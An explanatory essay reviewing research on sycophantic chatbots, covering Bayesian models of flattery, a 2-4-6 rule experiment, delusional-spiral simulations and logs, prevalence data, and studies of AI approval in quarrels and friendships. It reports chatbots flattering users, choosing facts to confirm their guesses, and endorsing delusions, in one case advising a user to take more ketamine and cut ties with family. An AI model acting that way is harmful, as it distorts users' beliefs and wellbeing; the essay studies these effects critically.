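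## How agreement from an AI model makes people more certain

Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that her business idea is good. She shows it to an honest reviewer, who praises 80% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones. Praise from this reviewer is 80 ÷ 30 ≈ 2.67 times as likely if the idea is good. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence, she should multiply her odds by that number. They rise from 1:1 to 2.67:1, which is a probability of

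2.67 ÷ 3.67 ≈ 73%.

If three such reviewers praise the idea independently, her odds rise to 2.67³, or about 19:1, and she can be 95% sure.

Suppose she instead asks a chatbot that praises every idea. Its praise is equally likely whether the idea is good or bad, so her odds should stay at 1:1 however many compliments she gets. Eylon and Heyd likewise argued that flatterers' compliments convey no knowledge. But if she mistakes the chatbot for an honest reviewer, three compliments would make her 95% sure of an idea that still has only an even chance of being good.

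She may not know whether the chatbot is an honest reviewer or a flatterer. If she thinks the two are equally likely, one compliment should raise her confidence to 58%, and three should raise it only to 60%. The later compliments add little because constant praise is a sign of flattery. By the third, she should be 79% sure that the chatbot praises everything. Conlon and Schwardmann think that experienced users make some allowance for flattery. But judging how much to allow is hard, because people mostly see how a chatbot responds to their own ideas, and they don't know which of those are bad.

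### Examples chosen to fit a guess

Agreement can also make people more certain without any compliments, as when Rathje and colleagues' chatbots supplied one-sided facts about politics. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show mathematically that even someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence they get can become more certain in this way.

In their model, a learner sees some initial evidence, guesses what explains it and tells the chatbot. An honest chatbot ignores the guess and gives further examples from the real process. With enough of these, the learner will settle on the true explanation, provided it is among those they are considering. A sycophantic chatbot instead gives the examples you would expect if the guess were right. The learner doesn't know this and treats the examples as ordinary evidence.

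For example, 100 people might start with evidence that makes explanation A 60% likely and explanation B 40% likely. Under the model's assumption that people suggest each explanation in proportion to how likely they think it is, 60 people suggest A and 40 suggest B. Each person then sees many examples that fit their guess. In the end, 60 people are almost sure of A and 40 are almost sure of B, but the average confidence in A is still 60% and no more people are right than at the start.

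Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that, averaged over all the guesses people might make and the examples they might receive, belief in each explanation is the same after the chatbot's reply as before it. The proof assumes only that people are wrong about where the examples come from, as they are when they mistake a flatterer for an honest reviewer. It doesn't assume that they are vain or prefer good news.

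### The rule-discovery experiment

To test the model, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They asked 557 people to discover the hidden rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 with the help of a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even, though a natural guess is "even numbers going up by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, and the chatbot supplied the other two sequences.

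If someone guesses that a rule is "going up by two" and a chatbot offers 8-10-12 because it fits the guess, the person learns nothing about whether the guess is right. The sequence still looks like strong evidence, because a random draw would be much more likely to produce it under that rule than under a broader one, "any three even numbers". Using even numbers from 2 to 20, only eight sequences go up by two, while 1,000 fit the broader rule if repeats are allowed. A random draw is therefore 125 times as likely to produce 8-10-12 under the narrower rule.

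The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot. Four of them compare as follows:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
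| No instructions on this (default GPT) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People using default GPT became 5.4 points more confident, although about 94% of them still had the wrong rule. The effect size (d = 0.24) is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes within that group, so it can't be compared with a d for the difference between two groups.

This rise is small compared with the 62-point gap between default GPT and the random sequences. Most of that gap arose because people who saw random sequences lost confidence when their first guess failed. Default GPT affected certainty mainly by keeping people from seeing examples that would have made them doubt their guess.

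Batista and Griffiths conclude that default GPT behaved much like a chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses. The two groups did not differ significantly, but the formal test of similarity was lenient. Discovery rates within 11.9 percentage points of each other counted as equivalent, a margin twice default GPT's entire discovery rate. Discovery also did not differ significantly in the planned comparison between sequences that fitted people's guesses and sequences that contradicted them. The comparison with random sequences is much stronger statistically, but the researchers had not planned it. About 16% of the people who saw random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses, which may somewhat distort the confidence figures.

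When a user states a rule and asks for help, default GPT may treat this as a request to illustrate the rule, without any aim of pleasing the user. Batista and Griffiths list this as a possible cause of its responses, along with preference training and a tendency to continue a conversation in a way consistent with what the user has already written. The effect on the user would be the same in each case.

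In a fifth group, the chatbot enthusiastically praised people's thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to give. Of these people, 11.8% found the rule, slightly more than with default GPT, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Praise did not noticeably make the rule harder to find.

The game took about five minutes and nobody had a stake in the answer, so it can't show how agreement affects beliefs that people care about. Results from more ordinary conversations are mixed. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed everyday tasks with an objective chatbot, a default one, or one of two sycophantic ones. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the chatbots (p = 0.298). However, they rated the most sycophantic chatbot more respectful than the objective one (4.47 versus 3.66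 out of 5).

Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found that users of their sycophantic AI were no more certain than users of the neutral one. Talking a question through with any chatbot may be enough to raise confidence. Agreement may then matter most when clear contrary evidence exists and the chatbot leaves it out. In the rule game, a single sequence could refute a guess, but few everyday opinions are so easy to disprove.

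### How a small doubt could become a delusion

Some users' beliefs have changed much more over long conversations. In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental discovery in mathematics.

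These cases are often called "AI psychosis" or delusional spirals. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether agreement alone could produce one in a user who always follows Bayes' rule. They simulated conversations about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The user starts at even odds, and the true answer is "safe". Each round has four steps:

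1. The user voices an opinion in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two new facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer.
3. The chatbot makes one claim. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply makes whatever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not it is true.
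4. The user revises her belief, assuming that the reply was impartial.

Each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. Chandra and colleagues count a spiral as catastrophic if she becomes at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous (odds of at least 99:1). This takes 12 more replies pointing to danger than to safety, since 1.5¹¹ ≈ 86 and 1.5¹² ≈ 130.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened when every reply was impartial. The chance is at most (2/3)¹², or 0.8%, by the formula for a random walk of this kind. When every reply was sycophantic, spirals happened in half the conversations, depending on which opinion the user voiced first. Even one sycophantic reply in ten, on average, made them significantly more common.

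False claims alone do not explain this. The researchers also simulated a chatbot that made random claims regardless of the user's opinion. It misled users too, but less often than the sycophantic one at every level tested. A sycophantic reply makes the user more likely to repeat the opinion in the next round, which prompts another reply supporting it. Random errors don't build on each other this way.

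Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth made spirals rarer but did not eliminate them. Suppose the user says vaccines are dangerous. An impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports her 40% of the time. A chatbot that can choose whichever of two true facts better supports her fails to do so only when both suggest that vaccines are safe, which happens 36% of the time (0.6²). As long as she keeps voicing the false belief, 64% of the true facts she hears will therefore support it.

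Chandra and colleagues chose these numbers because they seemed plausible, though they say the overall pattern doesn't depend much on them. Their simulated user learns about the question only from the chatbot, whereas a real user might ask a doctor or a friend. Even occasional evidence from an independent source would slow or reverse a spiral. The model shows that agreement can be enough to produce a delusion in someone who reasons well but trusts the wrong source, but it can't show how often this happens.

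### What happens when the user knows

Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. After every reply, she revises both her belief about vaccines and her estimate of the chatbot's sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher levels, the rate fell again because the user soon recognised the flattery and stopped trusting the replies, so she learned very little from them and stayed near even odds.

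A chatbot that told the truth but chose which facts to share was more likely to mislead this informed user than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because selecting facts leaves fewer statistical traces than inventing them. They compare it to a result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

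The title of Chandra and colleagues' paper makes perfect reasoning sound less protective than it is. By probability theory, a user who starts at even odds and correctly understands how the chatbot works has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. The user who wrongly assumed the chatbot was impartial had a risk of up to 1 in 2. Most of the danger in their model therefore comes from that false assumption. But they rightly note that even a very small risk affects many people when a billion use chatbots.

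Real people may get less protection from knowing that a chatbot flatters them. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but continued to spiral. In the experiment reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), only labelling the adviser as an AI had no detectable benefit. Labels that described sycophantic behaviour and its effects changed how people saw the AI but did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice.

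One proposed explanation is that labels affect people's considered opinion of the AI, while its influence may come from users feeling understood and cared for. Similarly, Chan and Sengupta's shoppers distrusted a flattering store on reflection but kept a good impression of it. The simulation also requires much more of people than a label does. Its informed user recalculates the chatbot's reliability after every reply, which nobody can do while chatting about a problem at work.

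### Chat logs from people with delusions

Chatbot conversations with people who developed delusions show what agreement looks like over thousands of messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined 391,562 messages from 19 users. About half developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light, and about half discussed whether AI is sentient.

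The chatbots attributed grand significance to users in 37.5% of their messages and summarised what the user had just told them in 36.3%. They often restated an idea, extended it, and told the user that it was unique and had great implications. In 3.6% of messages, the chatbot claimed that other people admired the user or would. These users received thousands of compliments, far more than in the business idea example above.

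There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers used Google's Gemini and checked 560 of the labels themselves. Gemini's labels matched those chosen by most human raters 78% of the time. The match rate varied between categories, so the percentages based on its labels are approximate.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same users to study the direction of influence between users and chatbots. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages, and chatbots did so in 28.6% of theirs. The researchers built a statistical model that used earlier endorsements to predict whether the next message would endorse a delusion. Its predictions were significantly better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user as well as the user's influence on the chatbot.

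Delusional messages from users strongly raised the odds that the chatbot's next message would be delusional, but this effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier delusional messages had the largest accumulated effect on its later ones, raising the odds of another about threefold on average. They raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by a factor of about 1.5.

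The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model supports whatever the user has just said, so a user who voices a doubt will hear evidence for the doubt. A real chatbot that has already endorsed a delusion, however, may keep endorsing it after the user begins to waver. Training models to agree less with users might therefore not be enough, and Mehta and colleagues recommend also testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing something false.

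### Why these logs can't show cause or frequency

Many of the 19 users came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them emotionally. Journalists referred others. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the sample can't be used to estimate what proportion of chatbot users develop them.

It can't show that flattery caused the delusions either, because it has no comparison group. If chatbots praised everyone as lavishly, praise alone couldn't explain why these 19 people became deluded when most users did not. If chatbots praised people much less in ordinary conversations, the praise might have caused the delusions, or the delusions might have prompted the praise.

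Knowing the order of the messages helps identify cause and effect, but it doesn't settle the question. A man who is sleeping less and less may write increasingly grandiose messages whatever the chatbot replies. Mehta and colleagues try to account for this by including each user's earlier messages in the predictions. But their labels record only whether a message endorsed a delusion, not how strongly, and miss about a fifth of the users' delusional messages. An extravagant reply may therefore be a sign that the user's last message was more delusional than its label suggests. The reply would then help predict the user's next message even if it didn't influence the user.

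Randomly assigning people to a chatbot that encouraged delusions could separate these explanations, but Mehta and colleagues point out that this would be unethical. Safer experiments such as the rule game can test how agreement affects small, harmless beliefs, but researchers have to infer whether the same process can produce a delusion.

Clinical cases are hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes the first published case of new psychosis associated with a chatbot. The patient relapsed after stopping antipsychotic medication and returning to the chatbot, and either change could have caused the relapse. Augustin and colleagues hypothesize that sycophancy combines with two other features of chatbots, which imitate a user's language and tailor content to that user's history and ideas. They note that this hypothesis still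 needs testing.

### How often such conversations happen

Estimating how often conversations with AI models could distort users' view of reality requires a sample that was not selected for delusions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude models rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) were rated as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion or invented information. Sycophantic validation was the most common way conversations risked distorting reality.

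These ratings describe what might happen to a user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, such as having acted on it, in 0.048% of conversations. That is probably an underestimate, because users don't always report back to the chatbot. The share of users affected may also differ, because one person whose beliefs grow more distorted over time may account for many conversations.

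According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. But some people with psychosis would use ChatGPT even if it had no effect on them, so this is not an estimate of how many people it harms. OpenAI also warns that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than ill ones.

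The number found in medical records is much smaller. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. The true number may be much higher, because the search could find only patients whose clinicians had asked about AI and written down the answer.

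In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot appeared to amplify symptoms the patient already had, and in only three did it seem to trigger new symptoms in someone previously healthy. However, 17 of the patients were in their first psychotic episode, so many of the existing symptoms may have been recent. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable in this early phase. Someone who has only begun to suspect that strangers are watching him may still be persuaded otherwise, but a chatbot that agrees with him makes that less likely.

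## How AI affirmation changes people's view of their own conduct in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test whether a chatbot's approval affects people's decision to apologise after a quarrel. People who received approval for what they had done felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends than those who received disapproval. It is less clear how much of this difference came from approval and how much from disapproval.

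### Imagined quarrels

For the first experiment, study 2a, the researchers took four family disputes from r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. Each of the 804 participants read one dispute and imagined being its writer. In one of the disputes, an expectant parent shares the news of the pregnancy over Christmas at a brother's house. The brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and cries for the rest of the holiday.

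Participants then read a single reply. The approving replies were GPT-4o's own. The one to the expectant parent said, "You handled the situation as cautiously as possible", and that there was no reason for guilt. For the disapproving replies, the researchers had GPT-4o restate the forum's criticism in the model's usual style. The disapproving reply to the parent called their actions "poorly thought out" and suggested that such insensitivity was one reason the sister-in-law wasn't close to the family.

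After reading the reply, participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They then rated from 1 to 7 how right or wrong their own behaviour had been. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers combined the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship.

Study 2b repeated the procedure with 801 people to test whether it matters who gives the verdict. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although AI had generated all the replies.

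### Real quarrels

Study 3 had 800 people talk to a chatbot about a conflict from their own past. The researchers described four kinds of ambiguous dispute, such as leaving a sibling off the guest list for a small party or going to an ex's art show without telling one's partner. They kept only people who had experienced something "very similar", which excluded about half of the 1,713 they recruited. They avoided clear-cut wrongs such as theft and physical abuse.

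Each participant had an eight-round conversation with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Both versions had to be polite and empathic, and neither could suggest an apology or any other step unless the participant asked about one. That restriction makes it less likely that the disapproving chatbot talked people into apologising.

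The approving chatbot was not unusually flattering for its time. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5, both models approved of users at rates much closer to the approving chatbot's than to the disapproving one's.

Each gap in the table is the average after approval minus the average after disapproval. The percentages come from the researchers, and the Cohen's d values are estimates based on their published margins of error.

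| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| 2a: imagined, tone varied | +2.04 points (62%), d ≈ 1.2 | −1.45 points (28%), d ≈ 0.9 |
| 2b: imagined, label varied | +1.53 points (43%), d ≈ 0.9 | −1.03 points (21%), d ≈ 0.6 |
| 3: real, live chat | +1.04 points (25%), d ≈ 0.6 | −0.49 points (10%), d ≈ 0.3 |

The percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on how the researchers numbered the scale. In study 2a, people rated themselves on a scale from 1 to 7, averaging about 3.3 after a disapproving reply and 5.3 after an approving one, a 62% increase. On a scale from 0 to 6, the same answers would have given an increase of about 90%. The ratings themselves are more informative. On average, people who read a disapproving reply thought they had been somewhat in the wrong, and those who read an approving one thought they had been somewhat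 in the right.

The gaps were smaller in the live chats, probably because people already had an opinion about their own quarrel, whereas participants in the imagined disputes knew only what they had just read. Those participants also answered as the character would, so some may have reported how they thought someone would feel after hearing that verdict. The live chats are therefore a better guide to real quarrels.

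In all three experiments, approval changed people's opinion of their own conduct more than it changed their willingness to make amends, perhaps because people often apologise to keep the peace even when they think they were right. After the approving live chats, average willingness to repair the relationship was still slightly above the midpoint of the scale.

The live experiment can't show that approval made people's judgement worse, because nobody independently assessed who was at fault. Some participants had probably done nothing wrong, so the approving chatbot was correct and the disapproving one was pressing them to feel guilty. Being less willing to apologise is a harm only if an apology is due. For the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict provides an outside standard, and approval moved people away from it.

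The experiments came closest to measuring behaviour by having participants write a message to the other person in an imagined dispute, though they didn't have to send it or face that person. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. They also asked participants to explain "why you are in the right or in the wrong", so many may simply have repeated the verdict they had just read.

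### Tone, labels and trust

In study 2a, half of the replies had a warm tone, which made no detectable difference to how people judged their conduct. Warmth could still have strengthened or weakened the effect of approval on people's belief that they were right by up to about half a point, but that is small next to the two-point gap between approval and disapproval. Making a chatbot sound colder would therefore probably do little good if it still told people that they had behaved well.

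In study 2b, people who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less and thought it was of lower quality, but the researchers found no sign that it influenced these judgements any less. Approval had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign this perception, and people may have called a reply objective because it had already convinced them.

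Stanford University reports that participants called the approving and disapproving AIs objective at the same rate, and takes this as a sign that they couldn't tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. The evidence for this is thin. When people in the live experiment described their impressions of the chatbot, only 7% mentioned objectivity after approval and 8% after disapproval, so most participants' views on it are unknown. In Rathje and colleagues' political experiments, people saw the disagreeable chatbots as highly biased.

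Participants also preferred the approving chatbot. In the live experiment, they rated its replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more. Users may therefore be more likely to consult a chatbot about their next conflict if it wrongly told them they weren't to blame for the last one.

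These ratings compare a flattering chatbot with one that found fault with people for the whole conversation, so they can't show that people prefer flattery to a balanced response. Trust in the disapproving chatbot was still fairly high, at about 5 out of 7. In study 2a, a warm tone seemed to raise trust in the integrity of disapproving replies but not of approving ones, so friendliness may make criticism easier to accept without weakening it.

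### Why approval might make people less willing to apologise

Cheng and colleagues suggest that approving replies leave out the other person's point of view. In the live chats, the approving chatbot mentioned that perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages, while the disapproving one mentioned it much more often. Someone who left a sibling off a guest list might hear a lot about their right to a small party and nothing about how the sibling felt. The researchers cite earlier work in which self-focused states of mind, but not other-focused ones, made people less willing to make amends.

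This explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it. A chatbot can hardly explain why leaving out a sibling was wrong without mentioning the sibling's feelings. The difference in perspective may therefore be a by-product of the verdict, and the verdict may have changed people's minds. One of the imagined disputes suggests this, because GPT-4o's approving reply to the expectant parent acknowledged the sister-in-law's loss and said it was normal for her to be upset, yet still cleared the parent of blame.

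Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing approving replies that describe the other person's feelings in detail with approving replies that leave those feelings out. If people who read the first kind were more willing to apologise, a chatbot could do some good by describing the other person's feelings even when its reply approves of the user's conduct.

In the preprint of their paper, Cheng and colleagues also connect undeserved approval with research on moral credentials. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported in 2001, for example, that people who had been able to reject blatantly sexist statements were afterwards more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. Having shown that they were fair, they seemed to worry less about making a choice that might look unfair. Cheng and colleagues suggest that approval from a chatbot can give people a similar sense of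 having good credentials, even though they have done nothing to earn them.

The comparison is fairly loose, because Monin and Miller's participants first did something good and then made a different, more questionable choice, whereas Cheng and colleagues' chatbots approved of the questionable conduct itself. If chatbots do give people moral credentials, someone praised by a chatbot for being patient with a colleague should feel freer to snap at their partner that evening. None of the three experiments tested for this effect.

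Self-affirmation theory predicts almost the opposite, that reminding people of their good qualities makes them less defensive and so more able to admit a fault. How a chatbot delivers criticism should depend partly on which prediction is right, since a common way to soften criticism is to praise the person for something else first.

### Whether the gap comes from approval or from criticism

The main weakness of all three experiments is that they compared approval only with disapproval. In the live chats, people rated how much they were in the right at about 5.1 out of 7 after approval and 4.1 after disapproval. The researchers asked for these ratings only after the conversation, so the starting point is unknown. If people would have rated themselves 4.6 beforehand, approval and disapproval each moved them by half a point. If they would have said 5.1, approval had no effect and disapproval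 caused the whole gap. The second possibility is plausible because people often begin by thinking they were mostly in the right.

The criticism was also severe for quarrels over matters like an ex's art show or a short guest list. The disapproving chatbot was instructed to treat the participant's conduct as "morally unacceptable", whatever the participant said. Few friends would judge such conduct that harshly, and fewer would keep doing so for eight rounds.

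Disapproval is a fairer comparison in the imagined disputes, because the disapproving replies used the arguments that the forum had given the writers, and the approving replies were what GPT-4o had said about the same posts. The gap between their effects therefore estimates how asking GPT-4o instead of the forum affects someone who is in the wrong. This holds whether approval raised people's opinion of themselves or criticism lowered it, because either way the person who asked GPT-4o missed a correction.

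Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. This suggests that open flattery might have little more effect than a noncommittal answer. If a user already takes "Here are some ways to handle this" to mean that they did nothing wrong, an added compliment may not change much. The lack of criticism would then be a more important problem than flattery, and it is also where AI models and people differed most in their answers to requests for advice.

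Ibrahim and colleagues, including two researchers from the conflict experiments, later added the comparison with a neutral chatbot that those experiments lacked. They wanted to test whether users of their sycophantic AI had become less satisfied with real-life social contact because it took their side in quarrels and worsened their opinion of the other people involved. In a separate study, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict. The sycophantic AI did not lead people to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral AI did.

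The study was large enough to make this result informative. If the researchers divided participants equally between the two chatbots, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a d of about 0.17, and would almost certainly have detected one as large as the d of 0.6 that the live chats had on people's belief that they were right. The result counts against the idea that approval works by making people forget the other side, at least when the alternative is a neutral reply.

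The result from Ibrahim and colleagues doesn't overturn the earlier experiments, because the two teams measured different things. The main outcomes in the earlier work were people's belief that they were right and their willingness to apologise, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not report an effect on either. People can excuse themselves without blaming the other person. For example, someone who told a friend's crush about the friend's feelings might not blame the friend for being angry, yet decide after a flattering chat that there was nothing to apologise for.

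In their three-week trial, the sycophantic AI gave more self-focused and less prosocial (less considerate of others) advice than the neutral AI, and its users reported stronger intentions to act on the advice. So even if flattery doesn't distort people's judgement of a quarrel, they could treat others worse by following a chatbot's suggestions, without thinking any less of them.

The studies provide good evidence that a chatbot's verdict influences how people judge their own conduct, but much weaker evidence that flattery leaves people more self-righteous than a neutral answer or keeping the quarrel to themselves would. A decisive experiment would ask people how right they thought they were before and after the conversation, and would compare an approving chatbot with a critical one, a neutral one with the approval removed, and no chatbot.

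### What a friend would have said

In July 2026 *Science* published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts that the randomised experiments show a causal effect on users but questions the human judgements that the researchers used as a standard. Meng objects that highly rated online comments may not capture how people treat each other in real life, where they "are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

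This objection was aimed at the comparison between models and people, but it also matters for the conflict experiments. If a man would otherwise have told a loyal friend about the quarrel, who would have taken his side, then a flattering chatbot has done him little extra harm. Study 2b partly supports this, because the same approving words had about the same effect whether people thought they came from a person or an AI. Flattery from a friend might discourage an apology just as much. A chatbot would then be worse than a friend only if it flattered more often or was easier to reach.

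In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human standard is right, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion. They chose strangers' judgements as their standard because people often expect an AI to be impartial, and strangers have no stake in the quarrel. They acknowledge that close friends might answer differently, and say it is unclear whether that would widen or narrow the gap between AI and people.

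The standard should depend on what the user wants. Someone who complains to a friend may want loyalty and know that the friend is biased, but a user who asks a chatbot "Was I wrong?" may want an outsider's view. If they mistake the chatbot's approval for that view, it could mislead them more than a friend's support would.

### From intentions to apologies

All of these participants lived in the United States, and Cheng and colleagues caution that their results may not apply where social norms differ substantially. Norms about apologising, for example, vary between cultures. Where people apologise to restore harmony whoever was at fault, a chatbot's verdict might have less influence on whether they do so. It might also have more, if people there are less used to being told that they owe nobody an apology. The experiments didn't test either possibility.

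The experiments did not record whether anyone apologised. In the live chats, people said what they should do about a past conflict shortly after discussing it, and some of those conflicts may have ended long before. A small drop in stated willingness could disappear once the person sees how hurt a sibling still is. It could also matter more than its size suggests, because apologies are easy to put off and a slight loss of motivation may prevent one.

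## How AI affirmation changes relationships with friends and family

A chatbot that takes people's side could change their relationships even when nobody has quarrelled, if friends start to seem like hard work by comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in stages, examining what people want from those close to them, whether a sycophantic AI provides it, and how people then feel about talking to a friend. Their three-week trial also measured whether people's social lives changed. The effects were small, and the evidence for the separate stages is stronger than the evidence that each leads to the next.

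### What people want from friends and get from AI

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. The researchers randomly assigned them to imagine discussing it with either a particular person close to them or an AI chatbot. Participants rated how important different kinds of support would be in that conversation. In the second study, 391 people discussed such a situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI, then rated the support it gave.

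| Kind of support | Wanted more from someone close than from AI (d) | Received more from the sycophantic AI than from the neutral AI (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional: understanding and care | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem: validation and recognition of strengths | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty: confidence about what to do next | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational: practical advice and new perspectives | −0.04 | 0.07 |

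People looked to friends and family mainly for emotional and esteem support, the two kinds that the sycophantic AI increased most. The AI gave no detectable extra help with the problem itself, since neither figure in the last row is statistically significant.

Neither study compared talking to the AI with talking to a friend, so they can't show that the AI's support was as good as a friend's. The neutral AI may also have been unusually unsympathetic, because the researchers had removed validating language from its replies. Telling someone that a break-up must hurt is emotional support, even if you don't take their side. Some of the gap in emotional support could therefore come from ordinary sympathy, which a chatbot can offer without flattery.

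### What people expect from the next conversation

In the third study, 592 people named a friend, partner or relative they would normally consult about their situation. They discussed the situation with one of the two AIs, then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Users of the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18, p = 0.03). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26, p = 0.002).

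These shifts were slight, though somewhat larger when the confidant was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner. How close people felt to their confidant made no detectable difference.

Ibrahim and colleagues think that being easily understood by an AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends. But everyone in the study had just used one of two AIs, and talking to the one that never expressed approval may have made the thought of a friend unusually appealing.

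Feeling that you have talked enough isn't harmful in itself. Someone who has worked out how to ask for a pay rise doesn't also have to phone their sister about it. The feeling does harm if the sister would have mentioned something the chatbot left out, such as the pay rise they asked for only two months ago.

### Social life over three weeks

The three-week trial tested whether such expectations become lasting preferences. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. Users of the sycophantic AI still preferred to ask people, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than users of the neutral AI (d = 0.19, p = 0.034 after adjustment for multiple comparisons). The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the trial.

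Users of the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, by 0.19 points out of 7 (adjusted p = 0.022). The researchers preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so this result deserves less weight than the main outcomes. The two groups did not differ significantly on one of those main outcomes, how well people felt that others understood them (d = −0.08, p = 0.295).

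The group without AI did not take the weekly surveys that measured satisfaction, so the trial can't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or conversations with a neutral AI raised it.

The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (d = −0.03). Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that flattery changed how people perceived their social lives rather than how they behaved. But time is a crude measure of behaviour. Someone who followed the sycophantic AI's more self-focused advice might see friends as often as before but enjoy it less because the friends were annoyed.

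### Why satisfaction might fall

Ibrahim and colleagues' explanation is that the AI began to rival people as a source of understanding. Users of the neutral AI felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the AI, but this gap was only 0.13 points among users of the sycophantic AI.

They tested the explanation with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the intermediate step is the narrowing of the gap. The sycophantic AI narrowed it by 0.43 points, and the published result implies that each point of narrowing went with a fall in satisfaction of about 0.18 points. Multiplying the two gives

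0.43 × 0.18 ≈ 0.08 points,

or roughly 41% of the 0.19-point difference in satisfaction.

This is weaker evidence than the difference in satisfaction itself, because random assignment shows cause and effect only for the first number in the multiplication. The researchers could assign people to use a sycophantic AI, but they couldn't assign how narrow the gap would be. The second number is therefore a correlation, and something else may cause it. For example, a woman whose husband has been distant all month will probably feel less understood by people, which narrows the gap, and she will also be less satisfied with her social life, whatever her chatbot tells her.

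The way the researchers calculated the gap makes this problem worse. They subtracted how well people felt understood by the AI from how well they felt understood by others. Flattery clearly raised the AI rating but had no detectable effect on the rating for other people, and the AI rating alone did not account for the lower satisfaction. The explanation works only when the analysis includes how well people felt understood by friends and family, which would be related to social satisfaction even if AI didn't exist.

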